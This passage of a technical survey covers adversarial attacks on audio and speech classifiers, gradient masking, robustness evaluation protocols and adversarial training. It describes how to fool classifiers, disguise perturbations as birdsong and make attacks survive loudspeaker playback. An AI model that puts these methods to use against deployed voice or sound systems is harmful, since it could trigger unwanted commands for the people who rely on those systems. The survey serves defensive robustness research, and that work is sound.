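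| Representation | Clean accuracy | Fooling score, FGSM | Fooling score, basic iterative method | Gradient computations, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 71.3% | 0.991 | 0.995 | 2,791 |
| STFT | 92.2% | 0.990 | 0.963 | 3,342 |
| Mel | 90.2% | 0.986 | 0.977 | 3,521 |
| DWT | 94.7% | 0.940 | 0.951 | 4,684 |

No representation protected the network. The wavelet representation was slightly more robust and took more effort to attack, but its fooling scores still exceeded 0.9. Each score averages over many perturbation budgets, from 0.001 upwards with no stated maximum, so readers cannot tell from it how many clips failed at a given ε.

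Esmaeilpour and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness are inversely related. Some of their comparisons between models that use the same representation fit this. On ESC-10, the most accurate MFCC model was the easiest to fool for five of the six attacks. The pattern reverses across representations. The wavelet model was the most accurate and the hardest to attack, while the MFCC model was the least accurate and among the easiest to attack. The differences in fooling score are too small to give either pattern much weight.

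They describe spectrogram and waveform as interchangeable, but their attacks altered the cells independently, so the altered spectrograms may match no real sound.

One reason to prefer spectrograms was that they required less computation. In *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2019) argued that optimising over raw audio is very hard because five seconds at medium quality contain 110,250 samples. More samples make each step slower, but by 2026 the added time was modest. Carlini-Wagner, the slowest attack that Bhattacharya and colleagues timed on sound classifiers, took 13 seconds for a one-second command and 39 seconds for a ten-second street scene.

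### FGSM and PGD against newer networks

In the same 2026 study, Bhattacharya and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD on two networks still in wide use, AST and CNN14, as baselines for a new attack. Both baselines used ε = 0.01, and PGD took ten steps of 0.01 each.

| | AST, Speech Commands | CNN14, UrbanSound8K | CNN14, urban scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.4% | 86.2% | 76.7% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 91.1% | 48.5% | 13.3% |
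| Accuracy under PGD | 54.4% | 43.1% | 6.6% |
| Untargeted success, FGSM | 8.9% | 44.9% | 84.0% |
| Untargeted success, PGD | 45.7% | 50.1% | 92.2% |
| Targeted success, FGSM | 3.6% | 12.2% | 14.7% |
| Targeted success, PGD | 12.6% | 30.2% | 77.3% |

Accuracy and untargeted success add up to 100% for AST but only about 93% for CNN14 on UrbanSound8K, so the denominators apparently differ. The accuracy rows are safer to compare.

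The same ε harmed the classifiers to very different degrees. Vulnerability rises with clip length, from the one-second commands to the UrbanSound8K clips of up to four seconds and the ten-second urban scenes. This is what one would expect if small changes add up over more samples, but the networks, the number of classes and the clean accuracy also differ, and any of these could explain part of the trend.

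FGSM was poor at reaching a chosen label. The two CNN14 tasks have ten classes each, so an attack that always produced a random wrong label would hit its target 11% of the time. FGSM's success rates were 12% and 15%. PGD reached 77% on urban scenes, evidently because recomputing the gradient helped it move towards the target label.

PGD could probably have lowered accuracy further with smaller steps, since each step was as large as the whole perturbation budget of 0.01. On UrbanSound8K, ten steps lowered accuracy only five points below FGSM's result. Carlini-Wagner lowered it to 4.7%, but that attack had no 0.01 limit, so part of its advantage may come from larger perturbations.

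Bhattacharya and colleagues report neither an SNR nor a listening test for any attack, so it is impossible to tell how large the perturbations were. They describe the gradient-based attacks as working on waveforms. If so, the perturbation could be faint in a loud street scene and as loud as the recording itself in a quiet one.

Their own attack uses a neural audio codec, a network that compresses sound into a shorter sequence of numbers and decodes it again. A second network, trained beforehand, alters the compressed sequence so that the classifier mislabels the decoded sound. One forward pass takes less than 7 milliseconds. The attack changed the label of 96.6% of commands, 99.1% of UrbanSound8K clips and all of the urban scenes.

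These rates do not show that the codec attack is stronger than PGD at the same budget. The codec attack limits the change to the compressed numbers (to between −2 and 2) but does not directly limit the change to the waveform. Passing a clip through a codec also alters the sound slightly, and the paper gives no accuracy for clips that went through the codec without an attack. The codec attack's clearest advantage is speed, which would matter to anyone attacking a live audio stream.

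### Same accuracy, different optimiser

Two classifiers with the same clean accuracy can differ in robustness because they were trained with different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with two adaptive optimisers, Adam and RMSProp. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam and RMSProp divide each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move further than they would under SGD.

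Most of their experiments used images, but they repeated the comparison on Speech Commands. The table gives accuracy on the test recordings.

| | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.1% | 85.5% | 84.7% |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.001 | 55.8% | 54.7% | 52.4% |
| ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.01 | 70.0% | 60.7% | 59.6% |
| ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.1 | 9.8% | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.0001 | 75.6% | 72.0% | 70.5% |
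| ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.0005 | 36.7% | 29.2% | 31.0% |
| ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.001 | 13.5% | 10.2% | 11.0% |

Clean accuracy varied by less than one point across the three models, but accuracy under the smallest ℓ2 attack varied by ten points. The model trained with SGD was the most accurate under every perturbation. At the largest budgets, however, all three models failed on most clips, and SGD's lead over the runner-up was only about one point for the ℓ2 attack and 2.5 points for the ℓ∞ attack, so a defence is still needed with SGD.

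Ma and colleagues begin their explanation with linear models. If a model's output is wᵀx, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of ε can change the output by at most ε‖w‖₂, so larger weights make the model more fragile. Natural signals also contain frequencies that carry almost no useful information. They argue that training does little to constrain how a model uses these frequencies, and that adaptive methods tend to leave more weight on them.

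A small example shows how that happens. Suppose each input has three values, and every training input has a dot product of zero with the pattern (1, −2, 1). A linear model's gradient is a combination of training inputs, so its dot product with the pattern is also zero. One such gradient is (3, 1, −1), because 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. An SGD step along it leaves the model's weight on the pattern unchanged. A simplified version of Adam keeps only the signs of the gradient, so its step is (1, 1, −1), whose dot product with the pattern is 1 − 2 − 1 = −2. This step gives the model weight on a pattern that never occurs in its training data, and an attacker can exploit that weight.

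The audio evidence for the theory is thin. Ma and colleagues started all three optimisers at a learning rate of 0.1 on Speech Commands, but on images they gave Adam and RMSProp rates of 0.001 or lower. The higher rate suits SGD but may have put the other two at a disadvantage. The paper also calls the audio network M5, which takes waveforms, in one place and PreActResNet18, an image network, in another, so the units of ε are uncertain.

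If Ma and colleagues used waveforms as inputs, their results also bear on the 2026 baselines. In their tests, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 reduced accuracy on Speech Commands to 10–14%, while AST in the 2026 study kept 54% under PGD with ten times that budget. AST may well be more robust. But Ma and colleagues used attacks that Croce and Hein designed to avoid badly chosen step sizes, and the coarse steps in the 2026 study probably explain part of the gap.

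In the noise row, the SGD model still recognised more than half of the words under Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.001, which has a typical amplitude of 0.032. It recognised 13.5% under an attack that changed no value by more than 0.001, about a thirtieth of that amplitude.

### Transfer between models

An attacker without access to a classifier can compute a perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers. Published transfer rates range from zero to more than 75%, and the type of attack probably explains most of the variation.

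Subramanian and colleagues found low transfer rates when they tested the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner perturbations from each of their five networks on the other four. Among the three networks that share a log-mel front end (VGG13, CRNN and GCNN), 5% to 10% of perturbations transferred. Perturbations from those three never fooled the waveform DenseNet, and those from the log-mel DenseNet fooled it in 0.2% of cases. Similar inputs and similar architectures seem to help perturbations transfer, although the numbers are small.

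Both attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so they tend to stop just past the first network's decision boundary. The new labels DeepFool produced had an average confidence of only 35%. A second network whose boundary lies slightly further away will still classify the perturbed input correctly.

Esmaeilpour and colleagues found much higher transfer rates in their 2022 comparison, where 48% to 77% of the altered spectrograms also fooled a second image network. MFCCs had the lowest rates and wavelets the highest. Their attacks covered many budgets, some of them large, and a perturbation that goes well past one network's decision boundary is more likely to cross another's. The rates may also overstate transfer, because their MFCC models mislabelled about 30% of clean clips and the ratio may include such clips.

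Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, studied universal perturbations, which are fixed noise signals that an attacker can add to any clip. They computed them from 1,000 training clips of UrbanSound8K and tested them on 874 new clips, against five networks that take waveforms as input. The better of their two methods changed the label of 83% to 92% of the test clips, at average SNRs between 19 and 30 dB. Even a signal computed from a single clip fooled one of the networks about 70% of the time. On Speech Commands, a universal perturbation cut the accuracy of a contest-winning model to 19%.

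When Abdoli and colleagues added a signal computed for one network to clips classified by another, between 10% and 70% of the labels changed. The lower figures may reflect noise more than transfer, since Subramanian and colleagues found that white noise at 20 dB changed 21% of labels, though with other networks and sounds. Targeted signals made with Abdoli and colleagues' method transferred in only 10% to 25% of cases, and chance alone would give about 10% with ten classes.

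A white-box attack that succeeds on nearly every clip may almost always fail against a different model, particularly if it was tuned to be as quiet as possible. But an attacker can make success more likely by accepting a louder perturbation.

### What listeners notice

Papers on audio attacks often call their perturbations imperceptible and cite an SNR as evidence. Subramanian and colleagues, for example, infer from their SNRs that attacked clips are almost indistinguishable from the originals. Only a listening test can establish whether a perturbation is imperceptible, and it has to measure separately whether people still recognise the sound and whether they notice something wrong with it.

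*SirenAttack* (2019), which searches for perturbations with a swarm of candidate solutions, reports a listening test on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Each participant heard 20 clean and 20 attacked clips from Speech Commands and chose among ten words. Nobody heard an attacked clip as the word the classifier reported, a result that favours the attacker.

In listening tests by Abdoli and colleagues, people could hear the added noise but still identified the original sound. That noise was fairly loud, mostly 19 to 30 dB below the recording. Most of the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner perturbations in the 2019 experiments were quieter than that by about 20 dB or more, so the listening results do not carry over directly to them. They also do not carry over directly to FGSM, whose noise is easiest to hear in silent passages.

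An attacker can also make the perturbation sound innocent instead of making it quiet. *Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers* (2019) adds perturbations that resemble chirping birds to recordings of "yes" and "no" to make a command classifier output "stop". The study asked 25 people to write down anything abnormal and concluded from their answers that the chirps attracted little attention. Limiting ε does not address this kind of disguise, because birdsong may be loud by any norm and still arouse no suspicion.

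### Playback through the air

Most of these attacks feed the altered file straight to the classifier. When a sound is instead played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone, the equipment alters its frequencies, the room adds echoes, other sounds mix in, and the recording starts at an unpredictable moment. Perturbations tuned to exact sample values tend to stop working after these changes.

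Abdoli and colleagues report that their universal perturbations work poorly when played aloud. Esmaeilpour and colleagues found waveform attacks fragile even without a loudspeaker. Their attacks lowered the performance of several waveform networks by 30% on average, but changing the volume of an attacked clip, by multiplying it by a small random number, restored the correct label. Playing a clip aloud also almost always changes its volume, among other things.

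Attackers can prepare for these changes, at least in speech recognition. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) reports six altered recordings that a recogniser transcribed as the attacker's phrase every time. For each recording, 25 listeners had to pick the hidden phrase from a list of eight. For five of the recordings, only one or two people chose correctly, fewer than the three or so expected from guessing. These results show that attacks can still work after playback, but transcription differs from classification, so they are weak evidence of how often attacks would work on a sound classifier.

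### Evidence from success and from failure

If a perturbation that really stays within the budget makes a model mislabel a clip, the model is not robust on that clip at that budget, and no later experiment can overturn that result. The findings on undefended classifiers are therefore fairly secure, even where the papers are careless about SNRs or the denominators of their reported rates.

A failed attack is only weak evidence that a classifier is robust. AST kept 91% accuracy under FGSM, but PGD with the same ε reduced it to 54%. Smaller steps or several restarts might have lowered accuracy further.

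In these experiments, the researchers chose the recordings, made every perturbation themselves, and usually had the network's weights. A 92% success rate on urban scenes is therefore the chance that an attack works when somebody with full access tries it. The experiments don't measure how often attacks occur in use. Estimating that would require incident records from deployed systems.

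## How robustness is measured reproducibly

True robust accuracy is the share of test clips that the model labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on it, because an attack can miss harmful perturbations. Flaws in the search can only raise the measured accuracy, so careless testing makes a model look more robust than careful testing would. Developers who test their own defence also have little incentive to look for the attack that breaks it. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which certification methods supply for some models. With attacks alone, testers can only lower the upper bound as far as possible and describe the test well enough for others to repeat it.

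### Counting clips across several attacks

Suppose attack A makes a classifier mislabel 60 of 100 clips, and attack B makes it mislabel 55. A paper that reported only the stronger attack would put robust accuracy at 40%. But the two attacks don't fail on the same clips:

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| A fails | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

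Together, the two attacks break 75 of the 100 clips, so robust accuracy is at most 25%. An attacker can try both methods and needs only one working perturbation per clip.

Testers need to record the outcome for each clip, because two attacks' success rates don't determine how many clips at least one attack succeeds on. With rates of 60% and 55% on 100 clips, that total could be anywhere from 60 to 100.

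### When gradients mislead the attack

FGSM and PGD use the model's gradient to search for harmful perturbations. Under gradient masking, such perturbations exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them, so the model looks more robust than it is.

The scale of a network's scores can be enough to cause gradient masking. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the network's predictions, and the same perturbations still fool it. But if a clip's correct label originally scored 2 points higher than the runner-up, the gap is now 200, and the softmax function gives the runner-up a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the probability rounds to zero, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes exactly zero, and FGSM leaves the clip unchanged. The network then appears perfectly robust on this clip,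 but the tester could remove this false robustness by dividing the scores by 100 before computing the loss. Training can produce large scores unintentionally, because cross-entropy keeps falling as a correct label's lead grows.

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues catalogued the ways in which defences hide their gradients. According to Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, their attacks broke seven defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each kind of masking has a counterpart in audio and a remedy:

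- Rounding a waveform to 8 bits has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, and MP3 compression has no convenient derivative at all. An attacker can run the real operation when computing the prediction, then treat it as if it had left the sound unchanged when computing the gradient.
- A classifier that adds fresh random noise to every clip has a different gradient each time. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws of the noise.
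- A defence that cleans a recording in many successive stages can make the gradient vanish or explode on its way back through them. The attacker has to find a shorter or more stable route for the gradient.

Such attacks are adaptive, because the attacker designs them with the defence in mind. Testers also need repeated draws when they score random defences, since a single lucky draw can make a prediction look safe. Talluri proposes at least 50 draws for defences that clean inputs with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise step by step. Image researchers had overestimated the robustness of those defences by drawing too few samples and computing the gradients incorrectly.

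### Four signs of a failed search

Testers can often spot masking without knowing its cause, because it produces results that a competent attack would not.

A well-tuned PGD attack should nearly always do at least as well as FGSM, because the region PGD searches includes the perturbation that FGSM produces. FGSM may still beat PGD when PGD is poorly tuned.

If more steps don't strengthen an attack, it may be stuck, but a good attack also levels off once it has fooled the classifier on nearly every clip it can. A plateau after a steep drop in accuracy is a reason to stop adding steps. If a hundred steps lower accuracy no further than one step does, and most clips are still classified correctly, the attack is probably stuck.

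A black-box attack may beat a white-box one, although the black-box attacker knows less.

Finally, an attack has failed if accuracy stays well above chance at a very large budget. On a waveform between −1 and 1, ε = 1 lets the attacker set δ = −s and turn every recording into silence. A deterministic classifier must then give the same answer for all clips of the same length, so with 50 equally common classes its accuracy cannot exceed 2%.

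A badly configured attack produces the same signs as a model with masked gradients, so the tester can't use them to identify which problem is present. Both problems make the measured robust accuracy too high. Passing all four tests also doesn't prove that the attack was strong.

Published results contain several of these signs. The filter attack of Dettmer and colleagues multiplies each mel band by a gain between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. At ε = 1 the attack can set every gain to zero, which erases the spectrogram. They report that neither their version of PGD nor a random search finds this solution reliably, and they suspect that no trend in the loss leads towards it. The accuracies they report at the largest budget are therefore too high. They also compared PGD with random search, which is a useful test. PGD was significantly better in every combination of network and dataset except CNN14 on the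 musical notes of the NSynth collection, where gradients gave no demonstrable advantage.

*Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, from the open evaluation platform Armory, covers speech recognition, where the usual measure is word error rate. This is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken, so it can exceed 1 if the system adds words. The table gives word error rates for an undefended DeepSpeech 2 recogniser, which scored 0.10 to 0.11 on the clean recordings. A lower signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means a larger perturbation budget.

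| Budget | Untargeted PGD | Targeted PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 30 dB | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| 20 dB | 0.46 | 1.03 |

The untargeted attack did no more damage at 20 dB than at 30 dB, although 20 dB allows a larger perturbation. It also did less than half as much damage as the targeted attack, even though an untargeted attacker may use any perturbation that a targeted one finds. Each figure comes from only 100 recordings, but gaps this wide are unlikely to be due to chance. An evaluation that used only untargeted PGD would have greatly overestimated this recogniser's robustness.

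Another attack in the same evaluation became weaker with more iterations. The word error rate it caused fell from 0.63 after 100 iterations to 0.11 after 400, almost the same as for clean speech. This attack is also designed to make its perturbation inaudible, and the extra iterations may have served that goal instead.

A milder example comes from *RDI* (2025), which proposes a fast robustness score for neural networks. On all six of its networks for handwritten digits, the black-box Square Attack succeeded more often than PGD, by half a percentage point to two percentage points. If both attacks had the same budget, PGD probably needed more steps or restarts.

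### AutoAttack and its limits

Croce and Hein, who devised APGD, combined it with other methods in 2020 to create AutoAttack, which became the standard test for image classifiers. It consists of four attacks, and an input counts as robust only if all four fail:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores.
3. FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary.
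4. Square Attack, which makes random changes in square patches and keeps those that help. It uses the network's scores but no gradients.

The loss in the second attack is the difference of logits ratio (logits are the scores before the softmax):

−(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃).

Here z_y is the score of the true label, z_other is the highest score among the other labels, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the fraction unchanged, so the masking in the example above disappears. The formula requires at least three classes.

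Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published image defences. In all cases but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack doesn't need tuning for each model, so its results are also easy to compare.

A fixed set of attacks can still miss failures. Talluri reports that a later attack by Guo and colleagues outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The later attack targets losses made of several terms, where the gradient of one term can outweigh the others. Li and colleagues found gradient masking even in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight on robustness.

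Resistance to one kind of perturbation doesn't imply resistance to another. Dai and colleagues tested 16 image models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. Under the most harmful attack in each case, the models did worse than random guessing, as Talluri recounts.

AutoAttack also needs some adaptation for sound. Its gradient attacks work on any list of numbers, including a waveform. Its Square Attack changes square patches, which make some sense on a spectrogram, but on a waveform the tester has to replace them with something like short stretches of time. A defence that includes a codec or random noise also needs testing with an adaptive attack.

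### A protocol for audio classifiers

The following procedure covers the problems above and a few that arise before any attack begins.

1. Use the dataset's official split. ESC-50 comes in five folds and UrbanSound8K in ten, and their creators put excerpts from the same source recording into the same fold. Towards Data Science's *Urban Sound Classification with Librosa* quotes the UrbanSound8K creators' warning that reshuffling the clips puts related samples into both the training and the test set and inflates the scores. The correct method is to test on each fold in turn, train on the others and average the results.

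2. Split first and augment afterwards. Suppose a developer makes four pitch-shifted copies of every clip and then assigns 20% of all versions to the test set at random. The chance that a test clip's four relatives all landed in the test set too is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. More than 99.8% of test clips would therefore have a near copy in training. The network would probably be unusually confident on them, and this would inflate robust accuracy as well as clean accuracy.

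3. Choose settings on validation data. Robust accuracy often varies from one stage of training to the next, and a developer who picks the best version by its score on the test fold has fitted the model to that fold.

4. State which input the attack changes, in which norm and in which units. On a waveform between −1 and 1, ε = 0.5 is half of full scale. If the software reads the same file as 16-bit integers, ε = 0.5 is half of one step. For spectrograms, readers need the type of logarithm and the normalisation constants. It helps to give the resulting SNR too, which Lu and colleagues consider a more natural measure for audio than a norm.

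5. Test a range of budgets, from zero to one large enough to destroy the recording. Accuracy must never rise as ε grows, because every perturbation allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one. If the measured curve does rise, the tester can reuse the successful perturbations from the smaller budget.

6. Increase the number of steps, then the number of restarts, until accuracy stops falling. If accuracy is 48% after 10 steps, 41% after 50 and 39% after both 200 and 1,000, the first figure was nine points too high. Current audio studies often stop early. Heinrich and colleagues, for instance, tested five budgets between 0.001 and 0.2, but ran PGD for ten steps from one random start at each.

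7. Run several attacks and count a clip as correct only if it survives all of them. They should include one that uses no gradients and, if the model has a defence, one adapted to it.

8. Train the model several times with different random seeds, and repeat the attack on each version.

9. Release the code, the trained weights and the result for every clip. With the weights, other researchers can try a stronger attack on the same model. If they have to retrain it, they cannot tell whether a lower figure comes from their attack or from their copy of the model. A few attacked clips in a lossless format let readers judge the perturbation by ear.

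An attack with twenty restarts of 200 steps needs 4,000 gradient computations per clip, 400 times as many as one ten-step run. Testers can avoid much of this computation by dropping each clip once an attack has made the classifier mislabel it, so that the longest attacks run only on the remaining clips.

### How precise the figures are

One fold of ESC-50 contains 400 clips. If a model labels half of them correctly under attack, the standard error of that accuracy is

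√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025,

and the 95% interval is 1.96 times that in either direction, or about ±5 percentage points. The true figure for similar recordings could plausibly be 45% or 55%. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of clips:

| Clips tested | 95% interval around an accuracy of 50% |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 400 (one ESC-50 fold) | ±4.9 points |
| 2,000 (all ESC-50 folds) | ±2.2 points |
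| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

These intervals assume that the clips are independent. Several excerpts from one barking dog provide less information than recordings of several dogs, so the real uncertainty is greater. The formula is also unreliable near 0% accuracy. If an attack succeeds on all 400 clips, the formula gives an interval of zero width, but a true accuracy of up to about 0.75% is still compatible with the result.

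Comparisons between two models can be more precise if both are tested on the same clips. Suppose one model correctly classifies 30 attacked clips that the other gets wrong, the reverse happens on 12 clips, and the two are both right or both wrong on the remaining 358. The difference is 18 clips, or 4.5 points. Treating the two accuracies as unrelated would give an uncertainty of about ±7 points if both were near 50%, and the difference would look like noise. Accounting for the pairing gives about ±3 points, so the first model is probably better. Readers need per-clip results to do this calculation.

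Robust accuracy also varies with the random seed used in training. If five training runs give robust accuracies of 41%, 44%, 47%, 50% and 53%, the mean is 47% with a 95% interval of about ±6 points, regardless of the test set's size. Dettmer and colleagues trained each undefended model with five seeds and plotted these intervals. They were widest for ESC-50, where only 1,200 clips remain for training after one fold is set aside for testing and another for validation.

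A confidence interval for sampling error does not account for the possibility that the attack was weak. With a weak attack, a test on a million clips can give a robust accuracy of 50.0% ± 0.1 when the true value is zero.

### Software for running the tests

Foolbox is a Python library that runs the same attacks on models written in PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, so testers don't have to rewrite an attack for each framework. They can give it a list of budgets and get the outcome for each input at each budget, which makes it easy to plot accuracy against budget.

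The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM started, has a wider range of attacks and defences and accepts waveform classifiers. The tester specifies the valid range of sample values, and the attack stays within it. ART can also treat a step such as MP3 compression as part of the model under attack. Without this, a tester might attack the network alone, compress the result, and credit the compression with robustness that an adaptive attack would remove.

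Using a well-known library doesn't guarantee a strong attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that ranks attack implementations instead of models. It tested 102 implementations against nine image networks on two datasets, with the same limit on forward and backward passes for every attack. AttackBench kept the best perturbation each attack found, whereas many libraries return the last one.

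AttackBench scores an attack by comparing its result on each input with the best result from any attack. Suppose attack A needs perturbations of 0.002 and 0.006 to break two clips, and attack B needs 0.004 and 0.003. The smallest known perturbations that break the clips are then 0.002 and 0.003. At a perturbation limit of ε = 0.003, each attack breaks one clip, while the two combined break both. Repeating this for all inputs and limits gives a curve of the lowest known robust accuracy. An attack whose curve matches this one has an optimality of 100%, and the score falls as the area between the two curves grows.

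APGD was among the four best methods, but its score depended heavily on the implementation. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the version in the AdvLib library reached an optimality of 90.9%, while the version in ART reached 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Some implementations also crashed or handled labels incorrectly.

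AttackBench's figures apply to the library versions it tested, and the libraries may have changed since. All its networks classify images, so for audio it is best taken as a reason to check an implementation. One simple check is to run the attack on an undefended classifier with a large perturbation budget, which should reduce accuracy almost to zero. Another is to compare results from two libraries on the same clips.

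Auto-ART (Automated Adversarial Robustness Testing), which Talluri released in 2026, is designed to automate more of the evaluation. It offers more than 50 attacks, two of them specifically for audio, and runs two quick checks before any computationally intensive attack.

One of these checks looks at whether an attack has really finished. With a budget ε, a perturbation δ and the gradient G at the perturbed input, the first-order stationarity condition (FOSC) for an ℓ∞ attack is

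ε‖G‖₁ − Σ Gᵢδᵢ.

This condition measures how much further the loss would rise, according to the current gradient, if every value moved to the most harmful setting allowed by ε. In the two-variable example from the PGD description, where the loss rises by 2a − 3a² + b and ε is 1, the attack reached (0.5, 1) after four steps. The gradient there is (−1, 1), so the condition gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which means the attack has not converged. At the true maximum, (1/3, 1), it gives 0.

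A large value therefore suggests that the search stopped too early or that the gradient is unreliable. A small value is less informative, because the formula also gives 0 when the gradient is exactly zero, as in the network whose scores were multiplied by 100. An attack that never moved would then appear to have finished, so testers should also check the size of the gradient.

The other check is the score from *RDI*, the Robustness Diagnostic Index, which needs no attack. It measures how well a network's internal features separate the classes, and takes about a thirtieth of the time of a PGD test. For the six networks that classify digits, RDI gave exactly the same ranking as average accuracy under attack. *RDI* also includes an evaluation of speech-recognition models. The score gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on robust accuracy, so it can help a developer decide which models to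 attack first but cannot replace the attack test.

Talluri reports a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 between RDI's and AutoAttack's rankings of image models, which means that they put about 90% of pairs in the same order. The preliminary checks were right in 92% of the cases they flagged as gradient masking, but this figure doesn't measure how many cases they missed, which is the more dangerous error. Both results come from tests on CIFAR-10 images by the tool's sole developer and may not carry over to spectrograms.

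### A missing leaderboard

Image researchers can compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 186 entries in RobustBench's four tracks: 98 for CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ budget, 20 for CIFAR-10 under an ℓ2 budget, 38 for CIFAR-100, and 30 for ImageNet. Each track fixes the dataset, the norm and ε. RobustBench lists each model's clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack and architecture, and whether its developers used extra training data.

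A search of arXiv, the main repository for papers in this field, found no equivalent leaderboard for audio classifiers, but it would have missed one without an accompanying paper.

Armory has some of the parts needed to measure robustness reproducibly. Its *Scenarios* documentation defines a speaker-identification task with 40 speakers from LibriSpeech, a collection of read English. Each speaker has four minutes of speech for training, two for validation and two for testing. The task has two baseline networks, one that takes spectrograms and another, SincNet, that takes waveforms. One edition of the documentation lists their performance as "To be added", and a later edition links to a separate page of results.

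Armory also supplies ready-made adversarial recordings for SincNet. According to the file *librispeech adversarial*, they were made using PGD with ε = 0.3, a step size of 0.1 and 100 iterations. The strength of this attack depends on the norm, because an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 on a waveform between −1 and 1 would permit noise louder than most speech, while the same ℓ2 limit on a three-second clip at 16,000 samples a second would permit an average change of only about 0.0014 per sample.

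Fixed recordings like these are convenient for checking that software works, but they cannot measure a new model's white-box robustness because the attack used SincNet's gradients. A different classifier that labels them correctly has only withstood a transferred attack. An audio leaderboard would have to run a new attack on each submitted model, as RobustBench does, and its organisers would first have to agree whether ε applies to the waveform or the spectrogram.

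## Adversarial training and what theory predicts of it

Adversarial training aims to make a model more robust by training it on the same attacks used to measure robustness. Most of the theory and the largest experiments come from image recognition. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (about 3% of the brightness range).

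### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average worst-case loss:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where the maximum runs over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Mądry and colleagues used this formulation to unite attack and defence. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's.

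If the cross-entropy loss on a recording stays below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for every perturbation within the budget, the true label keeps a probability above one half, so no such perturbation can change the prediction. Training with PGD doesn't prove that the loss stays below this threshold, because PGD may miss the worst perturbation.

One training step works as follows:

1. Take a small batch of labelled recordings.
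2. Hold the weights fixed and run K steps of PGD on each recording, from a random start.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed recordings and its gradient with respect to the weights, treating each δ as a constant.
4. Update the weights to lower that loss.
5. Discard the perturbations and go on to the next batch.

The perturbations have to be new each time, because the old ones targeted weights that the model no longer has.

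A linear classifier with weights w = (1, −1) should give the input x = (0.5, 0.2) a positive score wᵀx. The clean score is 0.3. With ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1), which lowers the score to 0.1. One gradient step on the perturbed input (0.4, 0.3), with the logistic loss and a learning rate of 1, changes the weights to about (1.19, −0.86). This raises the clean score to 0.42 and the worst-case score to 0.22. An ordinary step on the clean input would also have raised the clean score to 0.42, but the worst-case score only to 0.21. The advantage is tiny, but training repeats the step many thousands of times.

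Step 3 treats δ as a constant, which needs justification because the worst δ depends on the weights. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't hold for neural networks, because many of their components have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

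They also found that adversarial training needs larger networks. Some small networks that could learn to recognise handwritten digits from clean images gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. A decision boundary that stays some distance from every training example is more complicated than one that only separates the classes.

### Four ways to write the loss

The earliest version, as Heinrich and colleagues recount, mixed clean and FGSM examples:

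c · L(f(x), y) + (1 − c) · L(f(x + δ_FGSM), y),

where c, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on clean accuracy. PGD training, the version in the steps above, drops the clean term and uses a stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues found that training on FGSM examples alone gave no resistance to PGD when the budget was large. At small budgets the loss is nearly linear, so FGSM finds almost the same perturbations as PGD and is a reasonable substitute.

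*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, which starts by splitting the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of examples the model gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share it gets right but an attacker can push across the decision boundary. If a model labels eight of ten clips correctly and an attack breaks five of those, the natural error is 20%, the boundary error is 50%, and the robust error is 70%.

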